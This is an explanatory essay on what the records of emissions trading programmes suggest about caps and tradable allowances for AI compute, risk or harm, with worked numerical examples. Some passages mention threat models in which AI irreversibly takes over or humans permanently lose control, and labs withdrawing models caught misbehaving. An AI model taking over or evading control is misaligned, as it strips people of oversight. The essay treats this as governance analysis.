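# What decades of emissions trading failures suggest about capping aggregate AI risk

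## How tradable caps work, and what three emissions programs achieved

Under emissions trading, or cap-and-trade, a government limits the total quantity of a pollutant and lets polluters settle who emits it. The government divides the total into allowances, usually one per ton, and a company must hand over one allowance for every ton it releases. Companies may buy and sell allowances, so the right to emit a ton has a market price. The United States started the first large program, against acid rain, in 1995, and the European Union followed in 2005 with a much bigger one for carbon dioxide. More recently, several writers have proposed a similar cap for developers of artificial intelligence, with allowances for computing power, estimated risk or harm done. Their case relies on the record of the emissions programs.

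Before 1990, nearly all pollution rules either set a uniform limit on emission rates or required particular equipment. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that such rules ignore how widely the cost of cutting emissions varies between plants, depending on their age, technology and fuel. A tradable cap is meant to exploit that variation.

Each year, the regulator typically issues allowances up to the cap, either free or by auction. Companies measure what they emit. A company that expects to run short can cut its emissions or buy allowances from a company with some to spare. On a fixed date, each company surrenders allowances equal to its emissions over the past year, and any company that falls short pays a penalty. In the EU, the deadline was the end of April, and the penalty rose from €40 a tonne in the first three years to €100 from 2008, according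 to *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020).

Most programs also permit banking, which means that a company may keep unused allowances for a later year. Banking rewards early cuts. It also means that the cap limits emissions over many years taken together, and no longer year by year. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022), in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, draw out a consequence that surprises people. If the cap is fixed and allowances are scarce, a recession or a new subsidy for wind power lowers the price of an allowance but leaves total emissions over the life of the program where they were, since somebody eventually uses each allowance. Economists call this the waterbed effect: push down in one spot and the water moves elsewhere. (The EU has since changed its rules so that some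 surplus allowances lapse.)

To see how trading saves money, suppose two power plants emit 100 tonnes each and the government caps their combined emissions at 140 tonnes, so they must cut 60. Each tonne cut costs 10 at plant A and 40 at plant B. A rule that treats the plants alike would require each to cut 30 tonnes, which would cost A 300 and B 1,200, for a total of 1,500.

Now suppose the government gives each plant 70 allowances and lets them trade. B will pay up to 40 for an allowance, because each one spares it a tonne of cutting, and A will accept anything above 10. Say they settle on 25. A cuts 60 tonnes at a cost of 600, emits 40, and sells its 30 spare allowances to B for 750, so B doesn't have to cut anything. Total emissions are still 140, but the cutting costs 600 instead of 1,500, and each plant ends up 450 better off than under equal cuts. The regulator doesn't need to know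 which plant can cut emissions at a lower cost.

An auction would lead to the same cuts. With 140 allowances on sale, B buys 100 and A buys 40, and the price in a competitive sale settles at about 10, the cost of cutting the last tonne required. The cutting still costs 600, but the plants also pay the government about 1,400 for their allowances. In standard economic theory, the final pattern of cuts does not depend on who receives the allowances first, provided that trading is cheap. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that this was useful in the American case because Congress could distribute free allowances in whatever way won the most support without harming the environmental result.

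Suppose instead that a recession reduces demand and each plant emits only 65 tonnes. Total emissions fall from 200 tonnes to 130, or 35%. The plants are under the cap without having tried to cut emissions, so allowances are worth nothing and the cap has caused none of the fall.

### Three programs

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was turning into acid in the atmosphere and falling on forests and lakes. The program aimed to bring yearly emissions 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The cap first applied to the dirtiest generating units, and in 2000 it was extended to nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States. Plants monitored their emissions continuously and faced a fine of $2,000 for each ton they could not cover with allowances. Compliance was close to 100%.

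The EU Emissions Trading System covers much more than electricity. It includes any combustion site with a heat input of 20 megawatts or more, along with refineries, paper mills, metal works and makers of cement, glass and ceramics. It covers 45% of EU emissions and 5% of the world's, according to *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024).

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is an agreement among northeastern US states to cap carbon dioxide from power plants only. Unusually, it sold most of its allowances at auction from the start, with a reserve price below which it would not sell. That price was just under $2 a ton in the early years (Murray, Maniloff and Murray, 2014, *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?*).

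| | Acid Rain Program | EU system | RGGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1995 | 2005 | 2009 |
| Gas | Sulphur dioxide | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide |
| Who needs allowances | 263 coal-fired generating units at first; about 3,200 units from 2000 | About 12,000 power and industrial sites in 25 countries at first | Power plants in ten states at first |
| Who set the cap | US Congress | At first, national governments, with the European Commission's approval | The member states together |
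| Early size of the cap | 8.95 million tons a year from 2000 | About 2.2 billion tonnes a year | 188 million tons a year |
| Main way of issuing allowances | Free | Free to manufacturers in the early phases | Auction |

### How much of the fall the programs caused

Emissions fell under all three programs, and advocates tend to cite the total decline. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) argues for tradable allowances on AI computing power and cites a drop of roughly 47% in emissions covered by the EU scheme. That figure includes the effects of the recession after 2008, the growth of renewable power under separate policies, and gains in energy efficiency that began before the scheme. A program's own effect is the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without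 the program, so researchers estimate it from sectors, firms or states that stayed outside the cap.

For each of the 25 countries, Bayer and Aklin compared emissions from the industries inside the EU scheme with emissions from the rest of the economy, from 1990 to 2016. There was no record of the covered industries' emissions before 2005, so they reconstructed one from the sector figures that governments report to the United Nations. For the years when both records exist, the totals agree to within about 3%. They then modelled how emissions had varied with national income and with shocks common to both groups, and used the uncovered sectors to project what the covered ones would have emitted without the scheme.

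Counting from 2008, covered industries emitted 11.5% less than projected (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 16.9%). Counting from 2005, the figure is 8.1%, which fits the common view that governments issued too many allowances in the pilot years. The reduction from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 7.5% of covered emissions and 3.8% of all EU emissions. (The 11.5% is an average over countries and years, which is presumably why it exceeds the 7.5%.) Two checks support the finding. Transport emissions, which the scheme didn't cover, show no comparable fall, and the effect disappears when the analysis uses a false starting date. But Bayer and Aklin also analyzed energy, metals, minerals and chemicals separately and found falls of 20% to 25% in each, which are hard to reconcile with 11.5% overall, so the size of the effect seems less certain than its direction.

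Oddly, allowances were cheap for most of this time, at about €5 for much of the period after 2013. Bayer and Aklin suggest that companies expected the scheme to last and become more expensive, and invested accordingly. This is plausible, but they did not test it with their data.

A closer comparison is possible within one country, because the EU rules depend on the size of each site rather than the size of the firm. A firm with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is in the scheme, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, even though their total capacity is the same. Colmer and colleagues used this to pair French manufacturers in the scheme with firms outside it that were in the same industry and had looked similar in 2000, before the EU announced its plans. The two groups' emissions moved together until 2005. The regulated firms' emissions then fell relative to their partners',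 by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. The researchers could detect no loss of output or jobs. Regulated firms also didn't start importing more carbon-heavy inputs, as one would expect if they had moved polluting production abroad. They seem to have bought cleaner equipment instead. The scheme accounts for between 28% and 47% of the fall in industrial emissions over those years, so more than half of the fall would have happened without it.

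This is probably the most careful evidence on the EU system, but it has limitations. The 95% interval around the second estimate runs from about 2% to 27%. Even after matching, the regulated firms emitted around two and a half times as much in 2000 as the firms they were compared with. The sample also leaves out power stations. Studies of other countries that Colmer and colleagues review have mixed results. They found reductions in Norway but none in Lithuania, and for Germany an earlier study found a sizeable cut but a later one found none.

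The American sulphur program has the most impressive raw numbers of the three. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants emitted 15.9 million tons in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. But cheaper rail freight caused some of the fall. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own freight rates, and the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Utilities were switching to this coal before the program began, and emissions from the units later capped were already declining. According to the best available estimate, which Schmalensee and Stavins take from earlier work, cheaper rail freight caused about one third of the reductions in the program's first years and the cap caused two thirds.

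Trading also cut costs, roughly as the two-plant example suggests it should. Estimates of the saving, compared with rules that dictate the method of control, range from 15% to 90%. The range is wide because the studies assume different alternative rules and look at different years. Part of the saving came from letting companies choose their own method. Only about a tenth of the units in the first phase installed scrubbers, the costly devices that remove sulphur from flue gas. More than half complied mainly by changing or blending their coal, a cheaper option that a law requiring scrubbers everywhere would have ruled out.

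The program's main benefit was an unexpected improvement in human health, which is why Schmalensee and Stavins say the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason." Acidified lakes and forests recover more slowly than scientists had assumed, and the ecological gains so far have been modest. But sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in, and evidence of their harm grew during the 1990s. Recent estimates put the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit is to human health.

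RGGI is the hardest of the three to judge. Emissions from power plants in its member states fell by about 30% between 2005 and 2009, largely before the cap took effect, and then stayed well below the cap. Some plant owners may have acted early, since states had begun to announce their membership in the middle of the decade. But the recession and the shale gas boom, much of it in neighbouring Pennsylvania, came in the same years, and gas emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy.

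To separate these influences, Murray and colleagues modeled the power sector in 48 states from 1991 to 2011. Their model estimates how much electricity each state generates, given prices, unemployment, weather and policy, then how much of each fuel the state burns, and converts that fuel into emissions. They reran the model with one influence removed at a time, such as by holding gas prices at their 2008 level or removing RGGI. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that emissions in 2009–2011 would have been 41% higher without RGGI and 24% higher without the fall in gas prices, while the recession made almost no difference.

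The published version, Murray and Maniloff (2015), lowers the estimated effect of RGGI to 24%, meaning that emissions would have been 24% higher without the program, or that the program made them about 19% lower. The program still accounts for about half of the region's decline. The size of the revision suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the model is specified.

Even the lower figure may be too high. At around $2 a ton, the price was a weak incentive, and the draft could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the program, such as the energy-efficiency schemes the auctions funded. The model also uses national gas prices, so if member states benefited more than others from the nearby gas fields, it would attribute some of that benefit to RGGI. Murray and colleagues also could not rule out that some generation had moved to states without a cap.

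The broadest survey of the carbon programs is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024). They searched nearly 17,000 articles, kept 80 that tried to measure cause and effect, and put 483 estimates for 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes onto a common scale. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the policy, and the reduction was statistically significant for 17 of the 21 policies. The estimated reduction for the EU system was 7.3%, very close to the figure Bayer and Aklin reached in tonnes. RGGI had the largest, at about 21%, though the same complication over shale gas applies.

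Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged 46% of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, although excluding those studies barely changed the average reduction. Publication bias mattered more. Journals prefer significant results, and small studies tend to produce them only when they overestimate the effect. When the team kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30% of the total, the average reduction fell to 6.8%, which is the safer estimate to use.

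Green's well-known sceptical review, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), covered 37 studies and concluded that carbon pricing generally cuts emissions by between 0% and 2% a year, and the EU system by no more than 1.5% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues present their result as much larger, but they measure the gap between actual and expected emissions, which can build up over several years. A cut of 1% a year for seven years opens a gap of about 7%, so the two reviews may be much closer than they appear. Both find that the policies reduced emissions during years when surplus allowances and low prices had persuaded many observers that the EU system was a failure.

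Schemes with higher prices did not reliably achieve bigger cuts. China's pilot schemes, with average prices below $8, reduced emissions by about 13%, against 7.3% in the EU at an average of $20, probably because cuts were cheaper to make in China and fewer other policies had already reduced emissions there. Within any one scheme, a higher price should still bring larger cuts, but there is little direct evidence on how much larger. The studies mostly cover years of low prices, and their data do not yet include the recent steep rise, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research acknowledges in its press release, *Carbon pricing works*.

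## Proposals for tradable compute, risk or harm allowances among AI developers

The Acid Rain Program counted tons of sulphur dioxide because sulphur dioxide did the damage. AI has no equivalent, so designers of a similar program for AI must first decide what an allowance permits. A compute allowance would let a company do a set amount of computing, measured in chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. A risk allowance would let it impose a set chance of catastrophe over some period, estimated in advance. A harm allowance would let it cause a set amount of damage, measured afterwards.

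Most proposals so far base allowances on compute, including Christoph's permits and the scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, also includes permits for chips and robots in *AI 2040*, a long policy scenario it published in July 2026 and calls Plan A. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains the main proposal to limit risk directly, although companies could not trade under it.

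| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | *AI 2040* | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of high-stakes models | Companies above a set level of computing | Firms adding chips or robots | Leading US AI companies |
| What the limit counts | Compute for training, weighted by assessed safety | Power used to serve customers | Chips and robots | Estimated existential risk per month |
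| Who sets it | A regulator | A governing body | The US, China and partner countries | The US government |
| How companies get their share | Auction | Free, by formula | Auction | The same ceiling for each |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators and random audits | The governing body | Inspectors from each country | Outside assessors working inside the company |
| Tradable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

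### Compute

Christoph would apply permits to training runs, the long computations that produce new models. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, based on their size and other signs of what the model will be able to do, and cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. Unlike a plain cap, the scheme would give each developer a risk weight that determines how many permits it needs per unit of compute. The weight would depend on independent evaluators' assessments of the developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse.

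Christoph gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each. A developer with a weight of 0.8 needs 80 permits, and one with a weight of 1.5 needs 150. The second pays $70 million more for the same run, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on safeguards that would bring its weight down to 0.8.

The weights also mean that the cap does not fix the total amount of computing. With 1,000 permits in circulation, developers could use about 667 units if they all had a weight of 1.5, and 1,250 if they all had a weight of 0.8. This is presumably intended, since the permits are meant to track danger, but it means the cap can limit danger only as accurately as the evaluations measure it.

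Enforcement would rely on random audits and rising penalties rather than live monitoring of every run. Auction revenue would pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Christoph compares the scheme to bank regulation, in which a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans, and notes that cloud companies already record customers' use of chips by the hour. But the proposal is a short sketch that does not specify who the regulator would be, how large the cap would be or how an evaluation would be converted into a number. Christoph also concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could become government surveillance of private research.

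Bornstein and Bedi mainly object that a few companies with enormous chip budgets have priced universities and small firms out of AI, and that data centres use more and more electricity. They want to reward efficiency. Their cap covers only inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) because they think a cap on development would be unrealistic and would damage research. Catastrophe is not their main concern, and as a safety measure their cap would miss the stage at which a company creates a more capable model.

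Each year, the governing body would give every covered company a number of allowances, for instance ten allowances of one megawatt each. The number is the company's output, in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and by an "assistance factor", which the governing body could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations. A company that uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or bank. (Since a company that computes more also receives more, the total is not really fixed in advance.)

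Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company's performance improves with the amount of computing, *x*, at a diminishing rate that depends on a constant *k*. If each FLOP costs *a*, the company's best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). Once allowances trade at a price *b*, each FLOP effectively costs *a* + *b*, because the company must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. The best *x* then falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). For example, if *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, computing falls by half.

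The algebra is correct, but it assumes a positive price instead of deriving it from the number of allowances. A tax of *b* per FLOP would have the same effect. If the governing body issued too many allowances, *b* would fall to zero, as in the recession example with two power plants, and companies would use as much compute as before.

*AI 2040* is far more ambitious. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the main protections against dangerous AI are inspected data centres and a ceiling on how capable models may be, which the two countries raise together. (The blog's author wrote some of the scenario's text.) The permits have more to do with economic growth. If AI let the American economy grow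 by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years, and China might act before that happened.

The countries therefore confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones and let the production of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes passages in which the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and AI chips equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100s. Strong demand pushes the price of a one-robot permit to about $200,000, at which 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion. According to the summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to fund a dividend for citizens.

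In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the limit as one doubling a year, apparently of the whole economy and not of chips. They add that each government would regulate its own companies and the other governments would check that it did. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that are hard to hide.

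The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. An equal number of robots per person would shrink China's lead, and the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, and suspects permits would cost more than $200,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A also has a cap-and-trade scheme in reserve for ordinary phones and computers. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's current supply, which nobody could assemble in secret. But if production grew enormously, somebody might be able to collect enough of them unnoticed. The plan therefore suggests acting if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level,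 which on present trends would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could cap production of ordinary chips and let manufacturers trade the right to make them, while allowing unlimited production of redesigned chips that cannot train AI. Consumers wouldn't need a licence but might pay more for laptops.

A much simpler proposal, from an online forum discussion, is to limit the number of AI models trained each year to three, for example, and have companies bid for the permits. The person who suggested it recognized that the permits would go to the companies that expected to make the most money, which are not necessarily the ones least likely to cause a disaster. One possible fix is to use Christoph's risk weights, so that a company with poor safeguards would have to buy more permits for the same model.

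### Risk

The AI Futures Project regards limits on compute as imperfect substitutes for a limit on risk. Under its August proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

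Risk has to be estimated in advance because nobody can wait to measure a catastrophe of this kind. A company near its ceiling could slow down, but it could also switch to safer methods that are ten times less efficient, pay for closer monitoring of its models, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. A cap on compute rewards none of these alternatives to slowing down unless it includes something like Christoph's weights.

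The 1% figure comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which supposes that AI would take 18 months to get from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period would carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With the ceiling in place, the chance might fall to 40% while American companies stayed ahead of China's. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1% a month for 18 months would together produce a risk of about 42%, close to the 40% target. These numbers are illustrative judgments. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

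But the ceiling applies to each company each month, so it doesn't limit total risk, which grows with the number of companies and the length of the period. If a fourth company joined and all four stayed at 1% for 18 months, the combined chance would be just over one half. If three companies slowed down and took 30 months, staying at the ceiling throughout, it would be about 60%. A regulator could lower the ceiling to compensate, but would have to keep doing so.

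Under a trading scheme, the government could issue risk allowances worth three percentage points a month for the whole industry and require each company to hold enough to cover its assessed risk. A new company would have to buy allowances from the existing ones, so the monthly total would stay at three points. Companies that could reduce risk cheaply would reduce it further and sell the allowances they didn't need, like plant A in the earlier example.

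Trading would also let riskier companies use the slack left by safer ones. Suppose three companies have assessed risks of 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% a month. Under a ceiling of 1% each, the first must cut its risk by half a point, and the total falls from 3 points to 2.5. If the companies can instead trade allowances totalling 3 points, the first can buy half a point from the third, and the total stays at 3. Trading would match the ceiling's result only if the government issued 2.5 points. It would also give every assessment a cash value, so companies would have even more reason to dispute the assessors' numbers.

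AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe. Competent assessors may also be scarce. For instance, a report on risks at AI companies by the evaluation organisation METR contains no numerical estimates. A government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove the bias. Monthly estimates also give companies little reason to fund safety research that would take years to produce results. The group therefore considers the risk ceiling the best system if the government runs it well and a poor one if it doesn't.

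### Harm

None of these proposals issues allowances for harm, but a regulator could do so by setting a total for the damage that AI systems may cause in a year, perhaps in dollars, and dividing it into allowances. At the end of the year, a court or an agency would determine how much damage each company's systems had caused, and the company would surrender allowances to match. This approach is attractive because nobody would have to predict anything.

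The closest idea to tradable allowances is one that Bornstein and Bedi mention in passing. A company would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. The scheme has no overall cap and no trading. With or without those features, it could work for fraud or faulty medical advice, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

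### Pacing and the White House accord

In 2026, most of the argument was about "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. AI Futures Project offered its risk ceiling as the last of four responses to the letter, and the other three are simpler.

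The first option is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers. Under the second, they would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish nearly all of the safety research, so a company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with its rivals. The government therefore wouldn't need to decide which research was really about safety. The third option would bar companies from using any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended.

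The government chose a weaker measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a voluntary agreement on four layers of safety controls and audits. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) joined it on September 29. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

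Gan, an economist, uses a mathematical model to argue that the accord will not slow anyone down. In the model, each company divides its compute between customers, safety and research into more capable AI. A company that moves faster is more likely to win the market but bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe at any company destroys them all. Three competing companies get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Requiring each company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, without limiting research, lowers the chance only to 53.6%. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partway.

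The model is weaker independent evidence for a cap than these numbers suggest, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and sets the strength of competition so that racing companies devote half their compute to research. The result also doesn't account for foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, so a delay of more than four years would almost certainly require China's agreement.

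Some writers would wait before imposing any limit. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that AI may soon automate AI research, but that it is unclear how dangerous this would be. It recommends deciding in advance what level of automation would pose severe risks. If AI crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Without this preparation, a public backlash might lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

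Members of the AI Futures Project want to start sooner, and by November they had settled on audited compute disclosures as a first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for each purpose and that outside auditors check the reports. Without audited reports, a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would add a 15% cap on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

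A limit on the share of compute a company can use to make models more capable resembles the old rules on emission rates more than it does cap-and-trade, because the total can keep growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to this work, so a 15% cap would cut that amount by about three quarters. But if the company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the amount used for this work would return to its original level in roughly a year.

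## Choosing what one allowance measures

Trading moves pollution from the seller to the buyer, which is harmless only if a tonne does the same damage whoever releases it. Carbon dioxide meets this condition because it spreads through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a power station in Poland warms the climate as much as a tonne from a cement works in Spain.

Sulphur dioxide forms particles that harm people downwind, so the damage from a ton depends on how many people live there. The economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn, writing for the Cato Institute in 2010, estimated that a ton released in a large eastern city does about 50 times as much damage as a ton released in the rural West. Yet the Acid Rain Program let power plants trade one ton for one ton anywhere in the country.

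### How sulphur trades changed health damage

*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated how these trades affected people's health in 2002. It compared actual emissions with a no-trade case, in which each generating unit emitted only what its own allowances for the year and any banked allowances it used would cover. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, so any difference in damage had to come from where the plants were. A pollution model traced the emissions to the air in each county and estimated the resulting deaths, which the researchers valued at $6 million each.

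Trading raised the damage by $2.1 billion in 1995 dollars, or 1.8%, and caused an estimated 386 extra deaths that year. The sellers were mostly in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and the buyers were in the Midwest and East. Part of the reason is that plants that find it expensive to cut emissions tend to buy allowances, and Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011) point out in *The social cost of trading* that these plants also tend to be where pollution does the most damage.

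The increase shrinks to $750 million if each death is valued at $2 million, and grows to $3.4 billion if the particles are as deadly as some later research suggests. Trading adds to the damage in every version of the estimate. The true figure may be somewhat higher than $2.1 billion, because state rules would have stopped some units from emitting as much as the no-trade case assumes.

Trading looks better in Chan and colleagues' comparison with a uniform limit on emission rates. For the 761 older coal-burning units they could model, a uniform limit with the same total emissions would have cost $200 million more than trading and caused $170 million more damage. They warn against comparing the $200 million saving with the $2.1 billion, because the two figures cover different sets of plants. Henry and colleagues, however, had earlier estimated that trading caused $4.4 billion to $5.4 billion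 more damage a year than a uniform limit would have, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's value for a life.

The two studies' estimates are much closer when they compare trading with no trading. Henry and colleagues estimate the harm in that comparison at $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion a year, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a year in health benefits from the cap itself.

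### Location-based allowances and trading ratios

Economists had a remedy more than twenty years before the program began. In *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, Montgomery (1972) analyzed a market in which each licence allows a set amount of pollution at a particular place, rather than a set amount of emissions. A plant whose smoke reaches ten towns needs licences for all ten. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983) explain in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* that this system meets any set of local air standards at the lowest cost, no matter who receives the licences first. But it forces each plant to trade in many markets at once. Krupnick and colleagues proposed a simpler system, in which plants trade emission allowances at unequal rates and may not make trades that would push pollution in any place over its limit.

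In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) instead propose an exchange rate between every pair of plants, based on the damage one more ton from each would do. In their Cato article, a plant in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, would have to buy 50 tons' worth of allowances from a plant in Klamath County, Oregon, to emit one more ton. The Oregon plant would then emit 50 tons less, so total damage would stay the same. Muller and Mendelsohn estimate that trading sulphur allowances at such rates would save between $310 million and $940 million a year.

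The exchange rates can be no more accurate than the damage estimates used to set them. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, argue that the estimates were not ready for use in regulation. The estimates implied that releasing more nitrogen oxides would reduce damage in many heavily populated counties, which leads to unattractive trading rates. *Efficient Pollution Regulation* also assumes that regulators know the damages with certainty.

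Even with good estimates, weighting allowances by damage might not have helped. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, modeled damage-weighted trading in a major US program and found that it would have left society worse off than ordinary trading, apparently because cutting emissions cost more than expected. So although the theoretical case for weights is clear, the practical case is mixed, even for pollutants that regulators can measure at the chimney and trace through the air.

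### The same problem between two AI labs

A compute allowance has the same weakness as a sulphur allowance if some developers are more careful than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs A and B each hold allowances for 50 units of compute a month. Each unit adds 0.0002 to the monthly hazard at A and 0.0010 at B, which has weaker safeguards. A's hazard is then 0.010 and B's is 0.050, for a total of 0.060.

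B now buys 30 units from A. Total compute is still 100 units, and both labs are obeying the cap. But A's hazard falls only to 0.004 while B's rises to 0.080, so total hazard rises 40%, to 0.084.

Correct risk weights would prevent this. B's compute is five times as dangerous, so B should need five times as many allowances per unit as A. If A gives up 30 units, it frees 30 allowances, which cover only six more units for B, so total hazard stays at 0.060. The example has the same structure as the Oregon and New Jersey trade, with labs in place of counties. The table shows what happens when A gives up the same 30 units under different weights.

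| | A's compute | B's compute | Total compute | Total monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.060 |
| No weights | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.084 |
| Correct weights: B needs five times as many allowances per unit | 20 | 56 | 76 | 0.060 |
| B needs only twice as many | 20 | 65 | 85 | 0.069 |
| B needs half as many | 20 | 110 | 130 | 0.114 |

Weights help even if they are too small, as long as evaluators rank the labs in the right order. If evaluators reverse the order, using weights is worse than using none.

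These mistakes also wouldn't cancel out across the industry. Suppose a unit of compute is worth $1 million to lab B. If B needs five allowances per unit, it will pay up to $200,000 for each, but if evaluators underrate the danger and require only two, it will pay up to $500,000. Allowances therefore tend to go to the labs whose danger evaluators underestimate, even if no lab tries to influence its score.

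The sulphur program's buyers tended to be the plants that did the most harm per ton. It's unclear whether AI allowances would also go to the labs that pose the most risk per allowance. A lab that skips slow safety checks may get more progress from each chip and so outbid its rivals, but a careful lab may earn more from customers who trust it and so be able to bid more. Nobody has data on this, so a regulator would be unwise to assume that the safer labs would buy the allowances.

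Compute poses a further difficulty that sulphur doesn't. The example treats danger per unit as fixed for each lab, but a lab that pools 80 units may train a model it could not have trained with 50, which would make its earlier weight too low. The danger of a unit can also change as AI improves. In the racing model described earlier, Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. If the share of compute going to each use is constant, those final three months account for only about a third of the compute, so a unit is roughly six times as dangerous then as it was before, even at the same lab.

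### Compute as a proxy for risk

Governments already use compute in AI law, but for a less demanding purpose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds because training compute is easy to calculate, outsiders can check it, and developers can estimate it before training starts. More compute also tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. But Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends the same limited use.

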